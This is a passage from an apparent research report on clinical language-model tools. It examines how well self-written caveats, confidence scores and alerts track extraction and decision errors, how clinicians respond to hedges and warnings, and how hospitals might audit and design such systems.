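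Reviewing the flagged answers made the results worse overall. The review corrected 5 of the 53 misses but changed 35 correct "no" answers to "yes".

### Disagreement with a second model

The cardiology study tested two signals in sequence. First, GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim in the answers with passages from the guidelines and rejected 606 claims. The researchers audited all 606 and found that 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines, 235 were mistakes by the checker, 50 were correct according to a different source, and 37 matched a different edition of the guidelines. A hospital might also count the last group as errors, since outdated advice could harm a patient.

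The checker accepted 14,274 claims. The researchers estimate from a blind review of 100 of them that 3.2% of the accepted claims, or about 452, were wrong. If so, the first check caught about 39% of all wrong claims (284 of 736). Their interval for the number of missed errors runs from 95 to 963, so the share caught could be from 23% to 75%.

The second signal came from a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which judged 300 of the accepted claims again and disputed 11. Of those 11, 3 were wrong (27.3%), compared with 2 of 89 drawn at random from the other 289 (2.2%). At a rate of 2 in 89, the 289 undisputed claims would contain about 6.5 errors, so GPT-5.4 disputed about 3 of an estimated 9.5 errors, a sensitivity of about 32%. With so few errors, a single different verdict would change this estimate considerably.

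*Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to a public database of cancer mutations, in which each entry summarises a published finding. Human curators wrote the entries, so this audit tests whether a model can find errors it did not make. A fine-tuned Llama model compared each entry with passages from the source article three times, and the system flagged the entry if any verdict disagreed with the curator's.

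In a random sample of 90 entries, 4 of the 14 flagged ones needed correction (28.6%), compared with 3 of the 76 unflagged ones (3.9%). Reisle and colleagues conclude that curators could find 57.2% of the errors by reviewing 15.6% of the entries. That estimate is based on seven errors, but they also reviewed every flagged entry among the 1,431 with a full article available. Of the 245 flagged entries they could assess, 91 needed revision, had a revision pending or had already been rejected. If 3.9% of the 1,153 unflagged entries were also faulty, the flags caught about two-thirds of the errors. The uncertainty in the unflagged sample alone gives a range of about 42% to 85% for that share.

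### Confidence values and a model's rating of ambiguity

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-linked and uncertainty-based staged framework for phenotype validation using large language models*, used uncertainty to decide which patients' records needed a manual check. Their framework, CLUES, determined from imaging reports whether patients had been in hospital because of a stroke. It calculated entropy from the models' confidence values and had three stages:

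1. The models classified 1,072 test cases without examples. Entropy was low for 507 cases and high for 565.
2. The models tried the 565 uncertain cases again, with some of the confident cases as examples. This left 285 uncertain.
3. People reviewed those 285.

Physicians had labelled all the cases, so the researchers could compare low-uncertainty cases with the rest. The F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.57 in the first stage, and 0.82 and 0.58 in the second. The signal separated easier cases from harder ones, but F1 scores do not convert directly into error counts. The 280 cases released after the second stage were less reliable than those released after the first, so a hospital using the framework would need to audit the two groups separately.

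*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a model's own remarks about the record. Llama 3.3 70B read reports of heart scans and graded the narrowing of each coronary artery using six categories. In the same response, it gave two ratings from 0 to 1, one for its confidence and one for how far the report allowed more than one reasonable interpretation. The second rating is a numerical version of an ambiguity flag.

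The language model's answer differed from a radiologist's reading of the report for 110 of 1,077 arteries. Both ratings predicted these errors with an AUROC of about 0.73, well above the 0.56 for unprompted hedges in Sadi and colleagues' study. But a simple statistical model reached 0.805 using only the severity of the narrowing, the amount of calcium in the arteries and which artery was involved. Adding either rating raised this only to 0.825, so most of the information in the ratings was already available from basic facts about the patient's disease.

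The researchers also measured the gap in token probability between the language model's two most likely choices when it wrote the grade. On its own, this gap predicted errors poorly (AUROC 0.58), but adding it to the simple model raised that model's AUROC to 0.862. When they split the arteries at the median gap, the less certain half contained 69 of the 110 errors.

The reference standard may have made the ambiguity rating seem better at predicting errors than it was. The model was instructed to use the lower grade when a report gave a range, such as "mild to moderate". If the radiologist chose the higher grade, the model's answer would have counted as an error, and the report would have been one with ambiguous wording. Only one radiologist read each report, and Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the model's errors from differences between readers.

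They also checked the scan reports against a more reliable test, in which doctors inject dye directly into the arteries. The model's grade and this test disagreed about whether there was a serious blockage in 42 of 138 arteries. In 38 of those 42, the model had read the report correctly. So a sign that the model had trouble reading a report is a poor guide to whether the report is right about the patient.

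### Review time and missed errors

The table compares the signals whose published results allow us to estimate both costs. The units are not equivalent, because checking a claim takes less time than checking a patient's whole record.

| What was checked, and the signal | Share flagged | Errors among flagged | Errors among unflagged | Errors caught | Reviews per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
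| Stroke records: similarity and retrieval | 9% | 64% | 3.8% | 63% | 1.6 |
| Cardiology claims: first checker | 4% | 47% | 3.2% | 39% | 2.1 |
| Accepted cardiology claims: second model | 4% | 27% | 2.2% | 32% | 3.7 |
| Cancer-mutation entries: model verdicts (random sample) | 16% | 29% | 3.9% | 57% | 3.5 |
| Coronary arteries: gap in token probabilities | 50% | 13% | 7.6% | 63% | 7.8 |
| "No" answers about symptoms: entropy | 17% | 9% | 5.4% | 25% | 10.8 |

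Checking a share of records at random would find the same share of the errors. The stroke pipeline found about seven times as many errors as the same number of random checks would have. The token-probability gap caught as large a share of errors as the pipeline, but only because it sent half of the arteries for review, and checking half at random would have caught 50% of the errors.

The signals at the top of the table compare the output with older records, the source text or the guidelines, while the two at the bottom measure the model's uncertainty as it answers. Caveats that depend on a fresh search of the record may therefore track errors better than those that only express the model's uncertainty. But the tasks and models differ too much to be sure, and the discrepancy in the stroke figures is unexplained.

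Kim and colleagues put the time for manual extraction of comparable stroke data at 15 to 30 minutes per patient. At that rate, a full review of all 1,166 records would take roughly 290 to 580 hours, compared with 27 to 54 hours for the 107 flagged ones. Reviewing only the flagged records would leave about 41 records with uncorrected errors.

### An audit of self-written caveats

An equivalent audit could start with 2,000 consecutive reports for one task, such as lung cancer staging. It should keep the incomplete and borderline reports that staging studies often exclude. It should also use the same model, prompt and reasoning setting as the hospital, because all three affect how often caveats appear.

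Two people would sort the remarks into missing-data flags, ambiguity flags and hedges, and set generic disclaimers aside, before anyone knows which stages are right. Abstentions need their own group because an output that gives no stage can't give a wrong one. For these, reviewers would instead record whether the patient's file contained enough information to assign a stage.

Suppose the 2,000 outputs have the same proportions as the invented set in the first section, so that 500 have caveats and 30% of those are wrong, while 10% of the other 1,500 are wrong. Reviewing a random 200 of the flagged outputs and 400 of the unflagged ones would find about 100 errors. The estimated sensitivity would be 50%, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 59%. With only 100 unflagged outputs, the interval would widen to about 34% to 66%. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their effort on the outputs without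 caveats.

Clinicians would stage each patient without seeing the model's output or knowing whether it had a caveat. Otherwise they might search harder for errors in the flagged cases and make the caveats look more sensitive than they are. Kim and colleagues say their reviewers were blinded to the model's outputs, but they also had the reviewers compare those outputs with the notes, so it is unclear what the blinding covered.

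The reference standard also needs to be checked. *One note in three* cites a company's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of the automated findings may have been false, but clinicians can clearly miss errors too. Automatically generated answers are not an adequate substitute for clinicians' judgments. A physician who audited the reference answers in *ClinicalBench* (2026) found that 24 of the 40 about uncertainty were not fully correct. Two clinicians should therefore stage each patient independently, using the same written rule for doubtful findings, and report how often they agreed before any discussion.

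After recording the stage, the reviewers would see the caveat and answer three further questions:

- Is it true of the report, and of the patient's whole file?
- Could the missing or ambiguous item change the stage?
- If the stage is wrong, does the caveat point to the cause?

Checking the whole file matters because a model can report information as missing when the file contains it. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a model left the stage missing in 12.2% of breast cancer records, compared with 3.1% for manual review, which suggests that it overlooked some stages or the information needed to work them out. The third question separates caveats that point to the error from those that happen to appear on an output containing one. A remark about the adrenal glands on an output with the wrong tumour size would count as a successful flag in the four-cell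 table, but a clinician who followed it up would check the adrenal glands and could miss the wrong size.

The analysis would have to weight the two samples by the size of their source groups, as in the stroke and cardiology estimates, and report each kind of caveat separately. It should also test simpler signals on the same records, including a confidence score and basic facts such as the extent of the disease. In the coronary study, such facts predicted errors better than the model's own ratings did, and caveats that only appear on more complicated cases would add little to that prediction. At 15 to 30 minutes per patient, two clinicians who each review all 600 records would need 300 to 600 hours in total.

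## How clinicians respond to uncertainty in AI-written text

A caveat on a wrong output prevents harm only if somebody reads it and acts on it. AI scribes give some evidence of how clinicians treat uncertain wording, because researchers can compare the software's draft with the note the clinician signed. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares 62,811 pairs of note sections from University of California outpatient clinics, which began trying two commercial scribes in late 2023. Hedges in such notes mostly concern the patient, as in "likely viral infection", so the study is only indirect evidence of how clinicians respond to caveats.

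### Hedges added and removed in signed notes

The researchers' program matched each sentence in a draft with the most similar one in the signed note. It treated near-identical pairs as unchanged and moderately similar pairs as rewritten. Sentences without a match counted as deleted or new. In the rewritten sentences, the program searched for 536 hedging terms among the words that differed. A clinician's change from "the patient has viral infection" to "the patient likely has viral infection" counted as one added hedge.

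In 4,803 sections, the words clinicians changed contained no hedge in the draft but at least one in the signed note. The reverse happened in 3,135 sections. Three reviewers had also labelled each term as making a statement less certain, more certain or neither. By those labels, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make the drafts they rewrite more tentative.

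Much of the increase in hedges may reflect longer text. The clinicians' replacement wording averaged 5.45 words per section, compared with 3.8 for the wording it replaced. The published averages imply about 2.9 hedging terms per hundred words before editing and 3.0 after. In sections with a hedge in either version, the rate fell from 5.5 to 5.3.

The comparison also leaves out hedges in sentences that clinicians deleted entirely. They deleted 216,199 sentences and rewrote only 52,542. If a clinician deleted the sentence "Early pneumonia cannot be excluded," the published counts would not include the removed hedge.

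The word list also has 386 terms for uncertainty and only 46 for certainty, so any added text is more likely to push the score towards uncertainty. The uncertainty terms include "or" and "if", at least one of which appears in eight of the ten most common swaps. But "if" can appear in an instruction, such as "Return if the fever persists", that expresses no doubt about the diagnosis. The most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", was a real weakening, but the scoring probably missed it because the labels have only one level of uncertainty.

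Even a genuine added hedge doesn't show that the draft was wrong, because the study did not compare the notes with patients' eventual diagnoses. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a kind of legal protection. Customs within a specialty may also matter, since dermatologists' edits moved towards uncertainty on average while endocrinologists' moved towards certainty. A scribe could have dropped a hedge that the clinician said aloud, as the models in Du and colleagues' study dropped hedges from summaries.

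The study shows that clinicians make a draft sound either more certain or less certain in roughly one section in ten. It can't show how many of the scribes' hedges clinicians kept, because the program examined only the words they changed.

### Experiments with lay readers

Researchers can measure how a hedge affects decisions by adding it to some answers at random and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 people recruited online, who were not selected for medical training. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight.

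For two of the groups, half of the AI answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was unrelated to whether the answer was right. The table shows the averages estimated by their statistical models.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Willingness to use the AI, from 1 to 5 |
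|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on both, which could have been due to chance.

Because the AI was right on exactly half of the questions, the first two columns show roughly which answers people stopped accepting. Agreement with wrong answers equals overall agreement minus accuracy, plus 50 percentage points. With first-person hedges, agreement with wrong answers fell from about 67% to 52%, while agreement with right answers stayed at about 95% or higher. This fits the researchers' exploratory analysis, which traced the improvement to people accepting fewer wrong answers.

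Because the hedges were random, participants couldn't have used them to identify wrong answers, so the hedges probably worked by making people check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Their accuracy was similar on both (75.7% and 73.6%), which suggests that the hedges made them warier of the AI in general. They were also less willing to use the AI in future.

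The benefit of the hedges depended on how inaccurate the AI was. People who never saw its answers did best, so the hedges mostly undid harm the AI caused. If a staging model were right nine times out of ten, the same amount of extra checking would uncover far fewer errors.

#### When readers cannot check

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 US adults, most without specialist knowledge, a model's answers to academic and trivia questions, along with its explanations. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, without being able to look anything up. With the models' ordinary explanations, these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities, which the participants could not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78.

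In a second experiment, the explanations were worded with low, medium or high confidence and came in three lengths. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The length of a long, fluent report may therefore reassure readers and weaken the effect of a brief caveat.

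Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the cases where it did. Readers' estimates improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

The two experiments suggest that a hedge improves decisions mainly when the reader has some way to find the right answer. Clinicians have an advantage over these participants because they usually have the patient's record and medical training, but they may have only a few minutes. Neither experiment tested a caveat that names a specific item to check, and neither specifically recruited clinicians.

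#### Small differences in wording

*I'm Not Sure, But…* tested hedges of a single strength, but readers also respond to how strong a hedge is. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) recorded how often people relied on an answer when it opened with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
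| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may be partly chance, but the difference between the first and last phrases is far too large to be. Reliance also fell much more steeply than in the medical search experiment, where people still agreed with most hedged answers. This may be because the medical search answers came with an explanation and links.

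If readers attach this much importance to wording, models need to choose it consistently, which Liu and Cohan's results suggest they may not do.

### Warnings that clinicians do not follow

Clinicians see warnings all day and may come to ignore them, which is called alert fatigue. The most detailed figures come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review what the clinical officer has written. Its alerts are only analogous to caveats, because they concern possible mistakes by the clinician rather than the model's own output.

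In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these encounters from 2024. They judged that the advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the clinicians made no changes in response in 62%. The 62% figure overstates how much useful advice the clinicians ignored, because the reviewers found no safety concern in 63% of the original notes.

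The reviewers considered 115 responses potentially harmful. Clinicians adopted the harmful part fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, or 58% in total. Follow-up reviews found no harm to patients from the bad advice. The tool also helped reduce a risk in the original notes in 118 encounters, about a fifth of those where the notes contained one.

In one of its errors, the model wrote that there were no signs of dehydration when the clinician's note did not mention hydration. This gave the clinician a reason not to examine the patient, whereas a caveat about the missing information would have prompted an examination.

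#### Red alerts before and after coaching

The second version of AI Consult runs automatically and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the clinician can open, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this version in 15 clinics. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

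Half of the clinicians were randomly assigned to see the signals. For the others, the tool ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared. The two groups together saw 39,579 patients. (The abstract gives 39,849.)

The main measure of response was the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check in at least one category was still red when the visit ended. At first, this share was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians saw the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who did not.

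Clinicians had not ignored every alert left in red. Some may never have seen the pop-up, because the tool was slow in the first month and did not display red alerts reliably. Others may have read the alert and had good reason to disagree. One clinician complained about a red alert for prescribing an injection, even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Because the technical fixes and the coaching overlapped, the study can't show how much each contributed.

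During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The researchers could not determine whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

A missing-data flag can match the record and still be impractical to show. In early tests at Penda, the tool raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues considered these alerts reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to document far more than was feasible in these clinics. The team therefore made the threshold for history more lenient and kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure.

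None of this directly measures fatigue, meaning that clinicians respond less as warnings accumulate. The closest evidence is that the clinicians who left the most visits in red improved at first, then slipped back towards the end of the study. Most of the others kept improving. Among clinicians who saw the signals, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, so clinicians can also learn from frequent warnings to avoid the problem.

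#### How often clinicians followed sound advice

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the second version in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The clinicians had no incentive or pressure to follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

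In 716 cases, the panel judged the clinician's decision about how far to follow the advice unjustified. Clinicians disregarded only 232 alerts entirely, so in at least 484 of those cases they had followed some of the advice. A hospital that records only whether staff acknowledged a caveat or made some change would miss this kind of partial response.

The experts also gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians with the tool, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of these clinicians' patients, compared with 2.0% of the other group's. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no effect, however, so there was no measurable reduction in treatment failures in a trial of this size.

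### Errors behind a green light

Clinicians can also misread the absence of a warning. Penda's first design for the automatic tool showed nothing when the model found no problem, and clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. The team added a green tick to show that the check had finished. The tick saves time, but a busy clinician could easily take it to mean that the decision is correct.

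In the study by Korom and colleagues, independent physicians rated a sample of visits without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. The table shows the share of visits with a clinically meaningful error in each category, grouped by the tool's final signal for that category. It includes signals the tool produced silently.

| Final signal | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
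| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours tracked errors for history, diagnosis and treatment, but a fifth of the green diagnoses and a third of the green treatments still had an error. For the choice of tests, the colour gave no useful information, and a clinician had no way of knowing that a green tick was less reliable there than in the other categories.

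The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), so some of the errors counted under green signals may be differences of opinion. This disagreement would also make the signals look less informative than they are.

These figures show that green signals missed many errors, but not that they made clinicians careless. Clinicians who saw the signals made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't, so the benefit of the alerts outweighed any complacency the green tick caused. Researchers could measure that complacency separately by comparing visits that began green with a visible tick to those in the silent group, where clinicians saw no tick. Visits from the first weeks would be best, because clinicians had not yet learned from the alerts.

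*I'm Not Sure, But…* provides a small test, among lay readers, of whether hedges on some answers make the unhedged ones seem safer. If they do, people who see hedges should agree more often with the unhedged answers. Agreement was 80.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. For unhedged answers, it was 84.7% in the group that saw impersonal hedges elsewhere but 79.5% in the group that saw first-person hedges, so there was no consistent effect. One participant did reason this way, writing that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time".

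### When caveats could leave more errors uncorrected

A hospital that shows fewer caveats to reduce alert fatigue risks more false reassurance, because more wrong outputs will have no caveat. Whether caveats help overall depends on how clinicians treat outputs with caveats and outputs without them.

Let *q* be the share of errors that clinicians would catch if there were no caveats, and *s* the flag sensitivity. Let *r* be the share of flagged errors that they catch, and *u* the share of unflagged errors that they still catch. Caveats reduce the number of uncorrected errors only if

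$$s\,r + (1-s)\,u > q$$

In the invented set of 200 staging outputs, *s* is 0.5. Suppose *q* is 0.3, roughly the share of planted errors that physicians caught in the experiment Fox and colleagues cite. If clinicians still read unflagged outputs as carefully as before, *u* is also 0.3, and caveats help when clinicians catch more than 30% of the flagged errors.

If clinicians stop checking unflagged outputs, *u* is zero, and they must catch more than 60% of the flagged errors to do as well as they would without caveats. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians followed 19.5% of red alerts fully and 76.8% at least partly. If they responded to caveats in the same way, the result would depend on how often a partial response was enough to correct the error. If only full responses corrected errors, clinicians would correct about 3 of the 30 errors in the invented set, compared with 9 without caveats.

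## Using caveats in decision support: design and regulation

A hospital can show clinicians the gaps in a record by displaying whatever caveats the model writes, requiring the model to fill in a field for every item, or having ordinary program code work out whether a missing item matters.

### Free text, required fields and outside rules

With free-text caveats, the clinician sees only the remarks the model happens to add. In the invented lung-cancer case, the model wrote "Adrenal glands not described" but nothing about the bones, another common site of metastases that the report leaves out. The clinician can't tell whether the model checked for the bones and left them out as unimportant or never checked for them. However, free-text caveats can flag a problem that nobody planned for, such as a report that seems to describe two different patients.

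Required fields remove that doubt because the model has to mark each item on a fixed list as present, absent or not documented. The bones get an entry whether or not the model would have mentioned them. In Fox and colleagues' study, similar per-fact checks found more omissions than an open question did. However, required fields make every gap look equally important. A form that returned five "not documented" entries for most patients would add to alert fatigue, and most of those entries would not affect the stage.

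Three options are also too few for staging. The radiologist described the subcarinal node and called it indeterminate, so "present", "absent" and "undocumented" are all wrong. Without a fourth option for findings like this, a form would lose the ambiguity flags. That would be a serious loss, because omission was among the rarer sources of doubt in the reports that Barlow and colleagues studied.

In a design with an outside rule, the model fills in the same fields but doesn't judge whether the gaps matter. Program code uses the fields to work out every conclusion that the missing items still allow, and prompts the clinician only if there is more than one.

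### How a range rule works

In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested an outside rule on six calculators that emergency doctors use for problems such as chest pain, pneumonia and suspected sepsis. A language model reads the note and marks each input as present, absent or unknown. The model must quote the exact words that support each value it reports, and the code rejects any quotation that does not appear in the note. The code then computes the lowest and highest scores still possible, which is the determinability test that Watanabe and colleagues used.

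The HEART score for chest pain, for example, treats 0 to 3 points as low risk, 4 to 6 as moderate and 7 or more as high. Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, contributes up to 2 points. If a patient has 2 points from other findings and no troponin result, the total could be anything from 2 to 4, which could mean low or moderate risk, so the system prompts for the result. If the patient has no points from other findings, the system doesn't prompt for it, because the total can't exceed 2 and the risk is low either way.

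The system asks its questions one at a time, because one answer can make the next unnecessary. Suppose a patient has 4 points, and troponin and the heart tracing, each worth up to 2 points, are both missing. The total could be 4 to 8, which is moderate or high risk. If troponin is normal, the range shrinks to 4 to 6, and the score classifies the patient as moderate risk whatever the tracing shows.

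#### Accuracy, questions and unsafe results

Vera Zúñiga generated 1,200 synthetic patients, 200 for each calculator, and had Claude Sonnet 5 write their notes. Each input had a 30% chance of being left out of the notes, and in half of the cases the notes did not contain enough information to determine the category. Some notes contained traps, such as a value from an earlier visit or one in unusual units. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the notes, and a program with access to the hidden facts played the clinician.

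The study compared the range rule with three alternatives. The first was to ask about every missing input. The second was to treat missing inputs as normal, which is the convention in MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculations. The third was to have the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 read the note and choose what to ask and when to answer. The last two columns of the table come from a second run with an unreliable clinician, who could not answer 10% of the questions and answered 5% wrongly.

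| Method | Correct category | Questions per patient | Answered too early | Risk category too low | Correct, unreliable clinician | Too early, unreliable clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every gap | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0% | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Range rule | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0% | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 2.7% |
| Missing treated as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 40.0% | 8.5% | 88.0% | 38.7% |

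"Too early" means the system gave a category while the gaps still allowed another. The range rule was as accurate as asking about everything and needed about half the questions. Opus did just as well with a reliable clinician, although 9.5% of its questions could not have changed the result. When the researcher made the notes messier, Opus did slightly better than the range rule with Haiku (99.8% against 98.6%). The rule's advantage is therefore more predictability than accuracy, since code of this kind never answers early and a hospital can inspect it.

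The method that treated missing values as normal put about one patient in twelve in too low a risk category. At least three-quarters of its early answers still happened to be right, because most findings in most patients are normal. With the unreliable clinician, it had the highest accuracy in the table because it asked few questions and so rarely asked one that the clinician couldn't answer. The range rule abstained in such cases, and the scoring counted each abstention as an error. When the methods did give an answer, the range rule was right about 97% of the time and the missing-as-normal method about 90%. A hospital that compared the two on overall accuracy alone could choose the missing-as-normal method, even though it is more dangerous.

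These results are optimistic in absolute terms. The notes were cleaner than real ones, and they were written by a model from the same family as Haiku, which a small comparison suggested raised the results by about 3 percentage points. Vera Zúñiga also applied the method, without the questions, to 584 published case reports about real patients. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the category, ranging from 13% for HEART to 90% for a rule that helps to exclude a clot in the lung. Treating missing values as normal gave the right category in 69% of the reports.

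### What a range rule cannot fix

The code treats the fields it receives as correct. If the model misses a documented finding and marks it "unknown", the result is usually an unnecessary question. If it marks an undocumented finding "absent", the range becomes too narrow, and the system may give a wrong category without asking a question. Two models in the study differed in this way. Haiku wrote "absent" for about 26 undocumented inputs across the 1,200 patients. Qwen3.5-9B, which runs on a laptop, overlooked 17% of the findings that a note explicitly ruled out, but it marked them "unknown". It needed a third more questions than Haiku and was slightly more accurate (99.8%).

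Checking the quotation catches invented text but not a genuine sentence that the model has misread, such as last year's kidney result. On the real case reports, Haiku's values agreed with the benchmark's 86% of the time. The true category fell outside the computed range in 7% of reports, and in those reports asking about a missing item would not have led to the right answer. Vera Zúñiga attributes these misses to extraction errors, mainly in HEART inputs. However, the published breakdown shows more misses for the kidney-function formula than for HEART. The benchmark often uses a different body weight in that formula, so some of the misses may be disagreements about the formula rather than extraction errors.

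Confidence scores can catch some extraction errors. In one version of the system, the clinician had to confirm any value that could affect the decision if the model's recalibrated confidence in it was below 0.9. The published rates imply 18 confirmations, which caught 9 errors. This flag precision of 50% is far higher than that of most of the whole-answer confidence scores described earlier. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 caught 10 more errors but required about 970 more confirmations. The recalibration used 30% of the same cases, so the cut-off might work a little less well on new notes.

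The rule also doesn't depend on how likely a finding is. It requires a question about any finding that could change the category, whether 3% or 40% of patients have it.

Many decisions, such as whether a frail patient should have surgery, have no rule to put into code, and the tumour board described earlier often settled on a plan while information was still missing. Cancer staging does have written rules, but someone must first decide how the code should treat findings the record doesn't mention. If it followed the staging conventions described earlier, it would return stage IIB for the invented patient without prompting for more information. If it treated the adrenal glands and the borderline node as unknown, the possible stages would range from IIB to IV, and it would prompt the user for both findings. A registrar might prefer the first version and a surgeon the second, since a metastasis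 would usually rule out surgery.

### Sending flagged outputs to review

Different caveats need different responses, so a single review queue would waste much of the information in them. If a missing item could change the decision, the software can send a question to someone who can answer it, such as the radiologist who has the images. If the model flags an ambiguity, a second reader should check the original report, and if it abstains, a person should do the task by hand. When a gap could not change the decision, the software can record it without interrupting anyone.

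Sometimes nobody can supply the missing item, and the hospital needs a default. Vera Zúñiga's system falls back on the highest-risk category still possible. When the clinician was unreliable, this put 10% to 13% of patients in too high a category. Cancer staging defaults to the less advanced category, so software that handles both tasks can't use the same default for each.

Reviewers' decisions also need checking. In Hooman and colleagues' study of cancer symptoms, reviewing flagged answers introduced more errors than it removed.

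#### Random checks of outputs without a flag

The law firm DLA Piper recommends that organisations record when staff override an AI system and use patterns of disagreement to monitor it. Such a log is useful, but it under-records errors in outputs without warnings, because clinicians mostly override outputs they have examined and are less likely to examine one that carries no warning. In the invented set of 200 staging outputs, half of the errors had no flag, and the log could miss nearly all of those.

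A random sample of unflagged outputs avoids this problem, but it must be large to show that errors are rare. If reviewers check 60 unflagged outputs and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%. To show that it is below 1%, they would need about 300 checks in a row without an error. Detecting a rise in the error rate takes fewer checks. If 10% of unflagged outputs are normally wrong, 100 checks a month should find about 10 errors, and a month with 20 would be unlikely to be due to chance.

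It would help to mix the sampled outputs into the review queue with caveats hidden at first, as in the audit outlined earlier. The hospital would then get a running estimate of flag precision and flag sensitivity from work it was partly doing anyway.

#### What to recheck after a change

A new model can change how often caveats appear, how many of them are false and which errors they miss. The hospital can keep a few hundred past records for which clinicians have already agreed on the right answer, then run the old and new models on them and compare the four-cell tables. Most of this is automatic, but clinicians still have to judge whether any new caveats are true. GPT-6 Sol's very different results on two sets of medical questions suggest that cut-offs for confidence scores also need resetting.

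The hospital should run the same test after changing the prompt or reasoning setting, even if the change looks trivial. In Fox and colleagues' study, adding one request about missing information to a judge's prompt more than tripled both its correct and its false flags. If the hospital uses the stored records to tune the prompt, it needs fresh records for the final test.

Stored records help little when the patients change, because they describe the old population. A clinic that refers sicker patients, or radiologists who adopt a new report template, can change both the error rate and the number of gaps. Vera Zúñiga simulated the effect of gaps by replacing the model with a perfect reader and varying the probability that a note omitted each input. Treating missing values as normal was right for 96.4% of patients when 10% of inputs were missing, 89.9% at 30% and 82.4% at 50%. Accuracy fell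 even though the method stayed the same, so a hospital can't rely on a test from a department with better notes.

The share of outputs with a caveat is easy to count and gives an early sign of trouble. A jump from 25% to 40% in a week means that something has changed. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a model can write the same number of caveats on different records. New staging rules require another check, since both the model and any outside code must switch to them, ideally on the same day.

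### The United States: guidance on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its 2022 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions on 6 January 2026, then replaced that revision with the current text on 29 January. Critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

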